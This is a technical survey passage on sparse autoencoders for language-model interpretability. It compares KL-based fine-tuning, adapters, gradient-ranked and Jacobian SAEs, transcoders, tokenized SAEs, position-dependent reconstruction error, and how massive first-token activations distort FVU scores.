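To see whether the features became more useful, Karvonen fine-tuned SAEs from the *SAEBench* collection for 15 million tokens and reran the benchmark. ReLU SAEs improved substantially on sparse probing and RAVEL but got worse on SCR and TPP. The changes for TopK SAEs were smaller and less consistent. They improved on SCR and TPP but got worse on RAVEL and on a test of removing knowledge from the model.

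ReLU SAEs have worse reconstructions before fine-tuning. Karvonen suggests that shrinkage may also lead them to learn less faithful features, which would leave more for fine-tuning to improve.

Chanin's advice against using SCR and TPP applies to these results, whether positive or negative. To measure noise, Chanin ran each test five times on one *Gemma Scope* SAE, changing only the random seed. With 20 ablated features, the number Karvonen used for the main results, TPP averaged 0.045 with a standard deviation of 0.016. By Chanin's formula, the scores of two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by about 0.063, more than the average score, to be distinguishable from noise.

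SCR is more repeatable, with a corresponding threshold of about 0.031. But on Chanin's artificial data, its correlation with true SAE quality fell from 0.65 when the test ablated 10 features to −0.31 when it ablated 50. Karvonen ablated 20, which is between a setting where better SAEs tended to score higher and one where they tended to score lower. Even with 10 ablated features, an ideal SAE built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

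Some of the other tests can't detect much of what fine-tuning changes. Chanin took a working SAE and shuffled its decoder directions, so that features were paired with the wrong directions:

| | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| RAVEL, separating attributes | 0.697 | 0.290 |

Sparse probing and automated interpretability depend only on when each feature is active, which the encoder determines. Fine-tuning changed the decoder weights more than the encoder weights in Karvonen's TopK SAEs and in the wider of the two ReLU SAE sizes. A steady score on these two tests therefore does not show that the decoder directions are still good.

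RAVEL depends on the decoder because it uses features to change the model's answers, so the opposite RAVEL results for ReLU and TopK are the most informative part of the comparison. However, RAVEL's scores differ in reliability. Chanin's threshold for single runs is 0.004 for the score that measures whether other attributes stay intact, but 0.075 for the score that measures whether the intended attribute changes.

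No benchmark score distinguished Chanin's SAEs as clearly and consistently as squared error did. This is a practical reason to keep reporting squared error, but Chanin points out that a perfectly repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing.

### Whether unshuffled text explains the lower scores

Even without SCR and TPP, the lower RAVEL and feature absorption scores of fully end-to-end SAEs need an explanation. Karvonen's test with larger batches doesn't rule out unshuffled text as the cause, because it covered only fine-tuning. The fine-tuned SAEs had already learned their features from shuffled activations, and the test lasted 25 million tokens. The end-to-end SAEs learned from scratch with one text per batch, for 20 times as long. A fair test would compare batch sizes across full end-to-end training runs.

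Until someone runs that experiment, fine-tuning is the safer choice for preserving the model's predictions. This matters in circuit analysis, where researchers trace how features at different layers produce an answer and put everything the SAE missed into an error term. Karvonen notes that this term is often among the most important contributors to the answer. Making it smaller therefore leaves less of the answer unexplained.

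### Adapting the model to the SAE

Chen and colleagues change the language model instead of the SAE. They insert a frozen SAE, add low-rank adapters to the attention and MLP blocks, and train only the adapters. They minimize the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the adapted model running on the SAE's reconstructions.

Adapters can go in every layer with a TopK SAE, because the number of active features is fixed. With a JumpReLU SAE, adapters in layers before the SAE could change that number, so Chen and colleagues adapted only the layers after the SAE for the JumpReLU SAEs of *Gemma Scope*. Training on 15 million tokens closed 30–55% of the gap between the model's loss with reconstructions and its original loss. The share was larger in larger models.

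Those results also show that the loss increase can provide little information about features. With adapters only after the SAE, the activations entering it don't change, so every feature keeps its direction and its strength at every token. The loss increase still fell by a third to a half because the later layers had learned to use the reconstructions better.

Much of this adjustment is simple. An adapter on only the first layer after the SAE achieved 88% of the reduction from adapting all the later layers. This is consistent with Karvonen's finding that a rank-2 adapter removed a shared error. But when Karvonen compared the methods on the same TopK SAE, fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than adapting every layer of the model and much better than adapting only the later layers.

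Chen and colleagues also compared their method with end-to-end SAEs trained on KL divergence alone, using 64 active features for both. On Gemma 2 2B, the adapted model reached a loss of 2.57 in 12 hours, while the end-to-end SAE took 243 hours to reach the same loss. The advantage was smaller on Llama 3.2 1B, where reaching a loss of 2.70 took 70 hours with adapters and 156 hours end to end. The end-to-end SAE also reached a lower final loss there, 2.67. The comparison may understate the speed of end-to-end training, since Chen and colleagues did not tune its learning rate.

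The method is especially useful when researchers insert several SAEs at once, because their errors compound. With seven SAEs in Llama 3.1 8B, adapters reduced the model's loss from 7.83 to 2.78. With three, adapters reduced it from 3.55 to 2.45, which was lower than the loss with a single SAE and no adapters.

One objection is that the SAE now explains a different model. Braun and colleagues froze the later layers so that they couldn't compensate for bad reconstructions, whereas Chen and colleagues train those layers to compensate. Chen and colleagues reply that running a model on reconstructions already changes it, and that the adapters bring its behaviour closer to the original. They also checked how the model reaches its predictions. Over 500,000 tokens, activations after the SAE were slightly closer to the original ones with the adapters than without them.

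This is good evidence against the worry that the adapted layers compute the same answers in a completely new way. The result is an average, though, and the loss got worse at 37% of tokens. Chen and colleagues have not shown that circuits found in the adapted model are more faithful to the original.

The benchmark results add little evidence. Sparse probing accuracy with one feature rose from 0.732 to 0.760, but this gain of 0.028 is below Chanin's threshold of 0.035 for single runs. SCR and TPP scores also rose, while scores for automated interpretability and feature absorption barely changed.

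### Choosing active features by their effect

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, keep squared error as the loss and change the rule that selects the active features. Their gradient SAE, or g-SAE, is a TopK SAE that ranks features partly by how much each one affects the model's loss. If $z_i$ is the strength that the encoder computes for feature $i$, and $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the model's next-token loss with respect to the activation, the ranking uses

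$$s_i = z_i\,\big(1 + \beta\,|d_i^\top \nabla_x L|\big)$$

The $k$ features with the highest $s_i$ stay active, each with its ordinary strength $z_i$. The product $z_i\,|d_i^\top \nabla_x L|$ is a linear estimate of how much the loss would change if the feature's contribution were removed. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of this estimate, and Olmo and colleagues use $\beta = 10^5$. In their measurements, $|d_i^\top \nabla_x L|$ was typically between $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $3 \times 10^{-5}$, so the second term in the brackets is usually between 2 and 3.

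Suppose one feature has a strength of 10 and a gradient term of 0.000001, and another has a strength of 4 and a gradient term of 0.00005. An ordinary TopK SAE would rank the first higher. The g-SAE scores them $10 \times 1.1 = 11$ and $4 \times 6 = 24$, so it ranks the second higher. Only active features contribute to the reconstruction and receive updates, so the SAE has to learn to reconstruct activations from features that affect the output.

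The gradient is closely related to the sensitivity matrix $G$. If the next token $v$ is drawn from the model's own predictions, and $L_v$ is the loss on that token at the current position, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\big[(d_i^\top \nabla_x L_v)^2\big] = d_i^\top G\, d_i$$

A g-SAE therefore uses one observed token to roughly estimate the square root of a direction's sensitivity. This takes much less compute than calculating $G$, but it makes the loss depend on the token that actually comes next. The same activation can then have different active features if the text continues differently. A researcher who reads these features as a description of what the model had computed at that point could be misled.

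The g-SAE needs a backward pass through part of the language model both in training and in use, although Olmo and colleagues found no significant difference in computation on GPT-2. They found that putting the gradient itself into the loss was unstable and computationally demanding, so the g-SAE avoids this.

In GPT-2 small, g-SAEs increased the model's loss slightly less than TopK SAEs did at the same sparsity, with similar reconstruction error. With 32 active features, 34% of g-SAE features were dead, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for an end-to-end SAE. All three rates are high, perhaps because training used only about 14 million tokens, whereas Braun and colleagues used about 410 million.

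The clearest gain was in steering. Olmo and colleagues added a feature's decoder direction to the activation and measured the change in probability for the tokens it points towards. The average increase was more than five times as large for g-SAE features as for TopK features, and the probability of other tokens rose less. The most influential features were about equally strong in both SAEs, but the g-SAE had a higher average because fewer of its features had almost no effect on their tokens.

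Three human raters judged 384 samples without knowing which SAE each came from. They found g-SAE and TopK features about equally interpretable and end-to-end features slightly less so. Less favourably, the g-SAE had more features active on over 10% of tokens, and its decoder directions were closer to their nearest neighbours, which could mean more feature splitting.

A gradient also describes only the effect of very small changes. If a real activation lies on a plateau, as other experiments on GPT-2 suggest, a feature's gradient may be almost zero even though removing the feature would move the activation off the plateau and change the output a lot. Olmo and colleagues raise this problem but have no efficient solution.

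### Penalising connections between features

Even if two SAEs reconstruct the input and output of an MLP block well, the features on the two sides may depend on each other in a tangled way. An output feature that depends a little on every active input feature is hard to explain. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train the two SAEs together and penalise these connections. They keep squared error as the distance, the activations as the target, TopK as the selection rule and the language model itself. What they add is another term in the loss:

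$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \|y-\hat{y}\|_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|$$

Here $x$ is the MLP's input, $y$ is its output, and $J_{ij}$ is the rate at which output feature $i$ changes with the strength of input feature $j$. For two active features, the chain rule gives

$$J_{ij} = w_i^\top J_{MLP}\, d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the input feature's decoder direction, $J_{MLP}$ is the matrix of derivatives of the MLP's output, and $w_i$ is the encoder direction of the output feature. The entry is large when a push along $d_j$ moves the MLP's output along the direction that activates feature $i$. As in the ordinary L1 penalty on feature strengths, adding up absolute values favours a few strong connections over many weak ones.

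With 32,000 features on each side, the full matrix would have about a billion entries for every token. TopK makes the calculation feasible because, with only 32 active features on each side, at most 1,024 entries can be non-zero. Farnik and colleagues also derived a formula that needs only three matrix multiplications. Training a pair of Jacobian SAEs on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one standard SAE. Two standard SAEs would take about 66 minutes, so the penalty added less than 10% to the training time.

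On Pythia-410M, a penalty weight of about 0.5 made the connections far sparser, while the loss increase was only slightly larger and interpretability scores were similar. Larger weights worsened reconstruction, almost entirely in the SAE at the MLP's output.

Derivatives describe small changes, so two features with a near-zero derivative might still have a connection that appears only when the input feature changes a lot. To check, Farnik and colleagues reduced the strength of input features by 1, a substantial change given the median strength of 2.5. For 97.7% of 10 million feature pairs, the derivative predicted the change in the output feature almost exactly. This is much better support for a linear approximation than the g-SAE has, but it covers only a single MLP block, not the many layers between an activation and the model's predictions.

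Farnik and colleagues also compared the trained model with one whose weights are random. High interpretability scores had not distinguished trained models from random ones in the experiments of Heap and colleagues. Connections were sparser in the trained model even with standard SAEs, and the penalty made a larger relative difference in the trained model. Sparse connections therefore depend at least partly on something the model learned.

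The penalty doesn't account for what happens after the MLP, so two features can have a simple connection without affecting any prediction. Squared error still determines which features the two SAEs need. So far, the method covers one MLP block at a time, and its fast formula applies to an older MLP design that most recent language models don't use.

### Predicting a component's output from its input

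A transcoder changes the target. An SAE on an MLP's output encodes that output and reconstructs it. A transcoder encodes the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the output $y$:

$$\hat{y} = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|y - \hat{y}\|_2^2$$

An SAE trained on an MLP's input has to reconstruct even the parts the MLP ignores. A transcoder is trained to predict the MLP's output from that input, so its features have to help predict the output, and it gains nothing by representing the ignored parts. Its loss is still squared error, so it can use capacity on parts of the MLP's output that later layers ignore.

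*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs trained on MLP outputs with transcoders and with a new version called a skip transcoder, which adds a term $W_{skip}x$ to the prediction so that a linear map can handle part of the MLP's computation. Each model trained on 8 billion tokens. In the results below, the interpretability score is how accurately a language model used an explanation of a feature to judge whether highlighted tokens activated it, and the loss increase is a percentage.

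| Model and active features | Score: SAE | Score: transcoder | Score: skip | Loss increase: SAE | Loss increase: transcoder | Loss increase: skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32 | 74.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M, 64 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 86.9 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M, 32 | 78.4 | – | 89.5 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 32 | 77.2 | – | 85.7 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
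| Gemma 2 2B, 32 | 80.5 | – | 84.6 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

Both kinds of transcoder had clearly more interpretable features by this measure. But the plain transcoder increased the model's loss more than the SAE did in both direct comparisons, so the improvement in loss came from the skip connection, not from changing the target by itself. The skip connection is a dense matrix that contains no features, and Paulo and colleagues leave its interpretation to future work. Some of the improvement may therefore come from moving part of the computation into a matrix that nobody has explained.

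The higher interpretability scores also have more than one possible cause. The SAE's encoder reads the MLP's output, while the transcoder's reads its input, and features of the input might be easier to describe whatever the training target. An SAE trained on the MLP's input would help separate the two explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one.

The differences on other tests were small. In sparse probing, skip transcoders performed about as well as SAEs, and slightly better in later layers. Feature absorption was about as common in transcoders as in SAEs, though the measurements were noisy. Paulo and colleagues expect this, because changing the training target doesn't fix inefficiencies in how sparse training divides concepts among features.

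A transcoder changes the target and KL training changes the distance, so researchers can combine them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* does this by training transcoders on KL divergence. The combination requires running the later layers during training, which a transcoder trained on squared error avoids by using stored inputs and outputs.

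## How reconstruction changes along a text

The losses described so far are all averages over tokens, usually with equal weight on every position except padding (*Beyond Token Scale*, 2026). Such an average hides two differences between positions that affect an SAE's error. An activation late in a text can contain more context than an early one, and the training data repeats some inputs far more often than others. For example, a common word may occur millions of times and a given paragraph only once.

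### Error by position

Gao and colleagues found that later tokens were harder to reconstruct, even though their texts were only 64 tokens long. The first token, which has an extremely large activation in many models, was especially easy to reconstruct.

Lieberum and colleagues plotted squared error against position for three *Gemma Scope* SAEs at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, leaving out special tokens. In all three, the error started close to zero and rose quickly over the first few tokens. After that, the curves differed:

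| SAE trained on | Error after the first few tokens |
|---|---|
| Attention output | Keeps rising, but is almost flat after 100 tokens |
| Residual stream | Keeps rising and levels off more gradually |
| MLP output | Peaks near the tenth token, then falls slightly |

Other layers, SAE sizes and sparsity settings gave similar curves. The loss increase was too noisy to show a clear trend, though it seemed slightly lower at the first few tokens, mainly for residual stream SAEs. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues published only averages over 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, with no curves by position.

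An SAE's average error also depends on how long the test texts are. Suppose an SAE has an error of 0.05 at each of the first 10 tokens and 0.20 at every later one. Its average error is 0.177 on texts of 64 tokens and 0.199, about 12% higher, on texts of 1,024 tokens.

### Why later tokens may be harder

Gao and colleagues conjecture that the residual stream contains more features at later positions. If so, a TopK SAE, which keeps the same number of features at every position, would keep too few at later ones. For example, an SAE that keeps 32 features can perfectly reconstruct an activation that is the sum of 20 equally strong, perpendicular features, but if the activation contains 64 such features, the SAE has to leave out half of its squared length.

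Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *Priors in Time*. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations at each position in two language models and found that it rose steadily along the text, but stayed nearly constant in artificial data whose statistics did not change with position. They also found that the activations at the previous 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance of the current one. Some of this would be expected by chance, since 500 random directions cover about 22% of a space with 2,304 dimensions.

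They argue that standard SAEs are badly matched to this pattern because they apply the same sparsity rule at every position. Letting the number of active features vary does not fully solve the problem. The *Gemma Scope* SAEs use JumpReLU, which can activate more features at later tokens, but their error still rose. The sparsity penalty may be the reason. Each active feature adds $\lambda$ to the loss, so activating one lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than $\lambda$. In the SAEs behind the curves, $\lambda$ was 0.001 and the average squared length of an activation was 1, so activating a feature that accounts for less than 0.1% of a typical activation's squared length would raise the loss. If later tokens contain more of these weak features, the error grows.

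Repeated activations could produce a similar curve. An activation depends only on the tokens up to its position, so GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows only 50,257 different activations at the first position after a BOS token. At the second position, about 2.5 billion are possible. An SAE trains on the same early activations many times and can learn them almost individually.

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) give evidence in *Tokenized SAEs* that repetition matters separately from the amount of context. They fed single tokens, each preceded only by BOS, to GPT-2 small and measured the reconstruction error at layers 5, 8 and 11. Every token had the same amount of context, yet the error was lower for tokens that are more common in the training text. Repetition may therefore explain much of the steep rise over the first few tokens, where exact repeats quickly become rare. It is a less natural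 explanation for a residual stream curve that keeps rising long after that.

Neither explanation accounts for the MLP curve. Lieberum and colleagues speculate, without testing the idea, that attention is most useful for tracking long-range dependencies, which requires a lot of earlier text, while MLP blocks mostly do local processing, such as recognising short phrases. If so, an MLP's output would stop becoming more complex after a few tokens.

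### Texts longer than the training texts

Error rises gradually along a text as long as the test texts are no longer than the training texts. Beyond that length, an SAE can fail abruptly. The clearest case is RES-JB, a set of public SAEs that Joseph Bloom trained on GPT-2 small's residual stream, using texts of 128 tokens. In 2024, researchers ran them on texts of 1,024 tokens. Squared error and L0 were normal up to position 128. At later positions both rose steeply, so the SAEs were using more features and still reconstructing the activations worse. The model's loss when reconstructions replaced the activations also got much worse, although in late layers it stayed fairly low until about position 200.

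SAE reconstructions did the most harm at early layers, and the harm showed up on long passages. In the Children's Book Test, the model reads 20 sentences and then fills in a missing word in the next one. GPT-2 small got 41.9% of 1,000 questions right. Its accuracy fell to about zero with reconstructions at an early layer, and to about two thirds of its original level with reconstructions at late layers. On LAMBADA, which has shorter passages, reconstructions at early layers did little harm. An SAE that seems fine on short prompts can therefore make the model fail at a task with longer ones.

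One likely cause is the way GPT-2 represents position. It has a separate learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions and adds that vector to the token's own vector before the first layer. When an SAE is trained on 128-token texts, its training data doesn't include the position vectors after the 128th. This probably explains the failure at the model's input, where an activation is just the sum of the two vectors. The explanation is less convincing for later layers, where activations are about ten times as long and the position vector is only a small part of them. Changes in activation length don't explain the failure, because the length hardly varied with position.

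*Llama Scope* reports a much milder problem. Its autoencoders were trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens and tested on 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens, eight times the training length, as in the GPT-2 experiment. In the last 1,024 tokens, the squared error was only 12% higher than on the training data and L0 had risen from 50 to 55, but both had levelled off by then. Some of the increase may be due to the documents themselves, which came from a long-text benchmark rather than the training data.

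Llama 3.1 represents position by rotating the vectors that attention compares, instead of adding position vectors to the residual stream. This may be why its SAEs performed better, but the two experiments also differ in the model, the SAE design and the length of the training texts.

The obvious remedy is to train on longer texts. Braun et al. trained their SAEs for GPT-2 small on texts of 1,024 tokens, which cover every position the model can use. He et al. expect that a small amount of fine-tuning on long texts would improve *Llama Scope*, but they left this for later work.

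### How frequent tokens shape the features

Repetition affects both an SAE's error and which features it learns. A feature lowers the average squared error by the amount it removes per use times the fraction of tokens where it is used. If one token makes up 4% of the text and a feature for it removes a squared error of 1 each time, the average falls by 0.04. A feature for a topic that comes up at one token in 10,000 would have to remove a squared error of 400 each time to lower the average as much.

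Dooms and Wilhelm found that the current token has a lot of influence on the activation, which makes its frequency matter more. In GPT-2 small, activations computed from only the last three tokens generally approximated those computed from the whole text well, even in deep layers. They also compared the last activation of many prompts with the activations of isolated tokens. In over 20% of cases, the closest match was the prompt's own last token or a near-identical one, even for Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

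In the layer 8 RES-JB SAE, 76% of the features activated on at least one isolated token. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35–45% of features mainly reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs, with some features in both groups. More than half of the first 21 features they examined by hand were of this kind, including one for "told" and one for "recipe" and "recipes". The features that did not respond to common short sequences seemed to have more interesting meanings.

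The 76% figure overstates the problem, because a feature for the topic of cooking could also respond to the word "recipe" on its own. The model also needs information about the current token, so a feature for it is not a mistake, but it takes up capacity that could go to something the researcher doesn't already know. A larger SAE doesn't necessarily help. When Dooms and Wilhelm compared SAEs of different sizes, features in the larger ones responded to fewer tokens each, so some of the extra capacity had gone to telling individual tokens apart.

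### A lookup table for the current token

Their solution is to give the decoder the current token for free. A tokenized SAE has a table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary, and it adds the current token's vector to the reconstruction:

$$\hat{x}_t = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x_t)\,d_i + T_{v_t}$$

Here $v_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T_{v_t}$ is its vector in the table. The encoder is unchanged, so computing the feature strengths does not require the table.

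The benefit is easiest to see by splitting the variance. If $\mu$ is the average of all activations and $\mu_v$ is the average over the places where the current token is $v$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\|x-\mu\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|\mu_v-\mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|x-\mu_v\|^2$$

The first term on the right is the variance between tokens, and the second is the variance among different uses of the same token. A table of each token's average would account for the whole first term, so the features would only have to explain what the context adds. The loss would still be squared error, but features that only identify the current token would reduce it much less.

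The table and the features are trained together. Each entry starts at half its token's activation directly after BOS, and the encoder starts at half its usual scale, so that the two parts together roughly reproduce the activation. Dooms and Wilhelm gave the table a learning rate up to 100 times that of the rest of the SAE, because an entry is updated only when its token occurs. The table added 3–5% to the training time.

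At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. Across the layers tested, they reached the ordinary SAEs' final scores 6 to 10 times faster. The method also helped in Pythia-1.4B with 50 active features. The numbers below are the loss increase as a percentage of the model's original loss:

| | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
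|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 7.6 | 8.1 | 15.5 |
| Tokenized TopK | 4.5 | 5.5 | 12.1 |

These SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm saw no sign that the ordinary SAEs were catching up, but such a short run favours the method that learns faster.

The tokenized SAE also has many more weights than the ordinary one. With 12,288 features, a GPT-2 SAE has about 19 million weights, and the table adds about 39 million. The table acts as 50,257 extra features, with exactly one active at each token. Counting that active feature would raise L0 by only 1, so it hardly affects the sparsity comparison. A stricter test would give the ordinary SAE as many extra features and see whether it used them equally well.

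Fewer than 5% of the features in the tokenized SAEs responded strongly to any isolated token. In a small blind study, Dooms and Wilhelm rated 20 features from each SAE for complexity, from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meanings. The average was 1.7 for the TopK SAE and 3.0 for its tokenized version. Ratings of how consistently a feature followed its pattern also rose, from 3.4 to 4.2. Dooms and Wilhelm caution against relying on so few features. The RES-JB SAE, which has no table, scored 2.5 for complexity and 4.1 for consistency, so the apparent gain depends heavily on which ordinary SAE is used for comparison.

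### Separating out the context

Lubana and colleagues take the opposite approach with Temporal Feature Analysis. It uses attention over earlier activations to predict as much of the current one as possible, then describes only the rest with a sparse code. They trained it on Gemma 2 2B and compared it with ordinary SAEs. Average reconstruction on web text was about the same, with Temporal Feature Analysis explaining 79% of the variance, TopK 78% and BatchTopK 79%.

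The division of the information changed. In stories with clearly separated events, the predicted part was much more similar between tokens in the same event than between tokens in different events. Ordinary SAE features showed little of this difference and mostly followed the parts of the activation that change quickly from token to token.

However, the predicted part is not sparse, which makes it harder to break down into nameable features. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* compared several methods while limiting each decoder to the few strongest activations per token. Temporal Feature Analysis lost much of its reconstruction quality under this limit.

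*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) changes the SAE's input instead. It averages the activations over a whole span, such as one turn of a conversation, and trains an ordinary SAE on the averages. It argues that many features of ordinary SAEs are low-level because much of a token's activation has to represent where the token is and what comes next. Averaging weakens what varies between tokens and keeps what they have in common. It also reduced the training set from 266 million tokens to about 1.58 million averages. However, each feature describes the span as a whole, so its strength doesn't show which token was responsible.

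### Features that respond to position

Some SAE features respond to a token's position regardless of the text. In 2024, Chughtai and Lau identified such features at GPT-2 small's earliest layer, where position vectors make up a large part of the activation. Braun and colleagues' maps of layer 6 suggest that the training loss affects how many of these features an SAE learns, since the region for late positions held far fewer features from the downstream SAE than from the local one.

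GPT-2's position vectors trace a helix that makes roughly two turns over the 1,024 positions. In TopK SAEs trained on all 12 layers, the average feature strength also rose and fell about twice over the length of a text, or four times in layers 1 to 3. Setting the position vectors to zero or shuffling them removed the pattern, so they influence feature strengths well beyond the input. The pattern doesn't establish how many features are dedicated to position, because a slight shift in many ordinary features would produce the same average.

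A researcher can test whether a feature depends on position by shifting the text and checking whether the feature still activates on the same words. Gao and colleagues built this test into their automatic explanations by inserting a padding token at the start of the text. A feature for a phrase should still activate on that phrase after the shift, while a feature for position 12 should activate on a different word.

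### What to report

The simplest improvement is to publish FVU separately for each position $t$, averaging over texts $s$ but not over positions:

$$\text{FVU}_t = \frac{\sum_s \|x_{s,t}-\hat{x}_{s,t}\|^2}{\sum_s \|x_{s,t}-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

L0 and the loss increase belong on the same plot as reconstruction error. The failure of the RES-JB SAEs was visible in all three measures, but a rise in L0 can partly hide a problem that would otherwise appear in the error. If there is room for only one number, the length of the test texts should be reported with it.

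Researchers also need to know the length of the training texts, which can vary widely even among SAEs for the same model. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) lists several public releases for versions of Pythia-70M, including one trained on texts of 2,049 tokens and another on texts of 128. A 500-token prompt is well within the first SAE's training range but far outside the second's. Before interpreting a released SAE's features on long prompts, researchers can test it at several text lengths, as Delisle and Tan did for one on Pythia-160M, to see whether the difference in length matters.

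## Extreme activations at the first token and elsewhere

Text length also affects an SAE's scores because the first token's activation is far larger than the rest in many models. In GPT-2 small, Braun and colleagues found that first-token activations had a norm of about 3,000 at layer 6, while Lee and Heimersheim measured an average distance of about 82 between activations.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

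Massive activations are very large values in a few dimensions of the activation. They occur at the first token and sometimes at a few others. According to the earlier work that Delisle and Tan review, early MLP blocks produce them, and their values can be nearly the same regardless of the input text.

Massive activations appear to matter mainly in attention. For each token, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the earlier ones, and brings in information in proportion to the weights. When no earlier token has relevant information, many heads put most of the weight on the first token, which every later token can attend to. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A massive activation makes the sink easy to single out because attention blocks rescale each activation vector before using it, and a vector with a single huge component then becomes almost the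 same in every text.

PC1 in these models points almost exactly along the massive activation. To see how much the model needs it, Delisle and Tan replaced each activation's PC1 component with an average and measured the model's loss:

| | Original loss | PC1 averaged over all tokens | PC1 averaged at each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
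| Gemma 2 2B | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

GPT-2, Llama and Gemma need a large value at the right position, but the value can be the same in every text. A per-position average isn't enough for Qwen, presumably because its massive activations also occur at tokens whose position varies.

A few tokens can account for nearly all the variance. In the GPT-2 data, 1.4% of tokens had massive activations. If each has a component of 3,000 along PC1 and the others have about zero, the variance along PC1 is $0.014 \times 0.986 \times 3000^2$, or about 124,000. The SAE errors that Delisle and Tan report imply a variance of about 4,100 in all other directions combined. PC1 would then account for 97% of the total variance, the same share they measured.

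The texts were mostly short paragraphs, so first tokens were common. For texts of 1,024 tokens, the same calculation gives PC1 only about 68% of the variance. The share also depends on the layer. In Pythia-160M, PC1 accounted for 5% of the variance at the model's input, 93% in the middle layers and 64% after the last layer. In versions of the model with random weights, it never accounted for much more than 5%, so the imbalance comes from training.

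### A high score that hides missing content

FVU is an average over directions, weighted by variance. If PC1 has a share $w$ of the variance, the average splits into two parts:

$$\text{FVU}_{total} = w\,\text{FVU}_{PC1} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{content}$$

Content FVU is the fraction of variance unexplained after removing PC1 from both the activations and the errors. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, with less than 0.3% of their total squared error along it. Dropping the first term gives

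$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{content}}{\text{FVU}_{total}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w}$$

This ratio is called the dominance factor. In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ was 99.888%, which gives a factor of $1/0.00112$, or about 890. Total FVU was 0.00037, so the SAE explained 99.96% of the variance, which would normally be an excellent score. Multiplying by 890 gives a content FVU of 0.33, so the SAE missed a third of the variance outside PC1.

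The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in all nine models where they tested it. Five of them are below:

| | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 |

The Qwen SAE looks more than 100 times better than the Gemma 2 2B SAE by total FVU, even though it has the worst content FVU of all nine. Comparing total FVU is safer between SAEs for the same layer. If the test tokens are the same and every SAE reconstructs PC1 well, all the scores shrink by the same factor and their order doesn't change.

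A content FVU of 0.33 is still lower than simple alternatives achieve. For example, keeping the 64 largest principal-component coefficients at each token, again not counting PC1, gave a content FVU of 0.47 for Qwen.

### When the same tokens ruin the score

Massive activations can also make an SAE look far worse than it is. Noël scored a released *Gemma Scope* SAE with and without the first position, which held the BOS token. Explained variance was 0.863 without that position and −3.5 (an FVU of 4.5) with it. Cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction was about 0.93 at other tokens and 0.44 at the first.

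The effect goes in opposite directions because the two groups trained their SAEs on different tokens. Delisle and Tan included first tokens and special tokens, and a vector that is nearly the same in every text is easy to learn. Lieberum and colleagues excluded BOS tokens, so the *Gemma Scope* SAEs never learned to reconstruct them.

Suppose massive activations account for 97% of the variance and the SAE has an FVU of 0.2 on everything else. If the SAE leaves only 0.1% of the massive activations' variance unexplained, the overall FVU is $0.97 \times 0.001 + 0.03 \times 0.2$, or about 0.007. If its error on the massive activations is instead four times their variance, the overall FVU is about 3.9. The SAE reconstructs the ordinary tokens equally well in both cases, so the overall FVU is a poor measure of how well it reconstructs them.

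*Qwen-Scope* shows both effects within one release. Its SAEs trained without activations of extreme length, and Delisle and Tan tested them for Qwen3-8B with and without the longest 0.8% of activations. The SAEs below keep 50 active features:

| | Total FVU, all tokens | Content FVU, all tokens | Total FVU, filtered | Content FVU, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 | 1.02 | 178 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
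| Layer 18 | 0.23 | 20.8 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Layer 30 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

At layer 7, including the extreme tokens makes a reasonable SAE look worthless. At layers 18 and 30, including them makes the total FVU lower than the FVU on ordinary tokens. Layer 18 is the most misleading case, because its total FVU of 0.23 looks normal even though the error outside PC1 is about 21 times the variance there.

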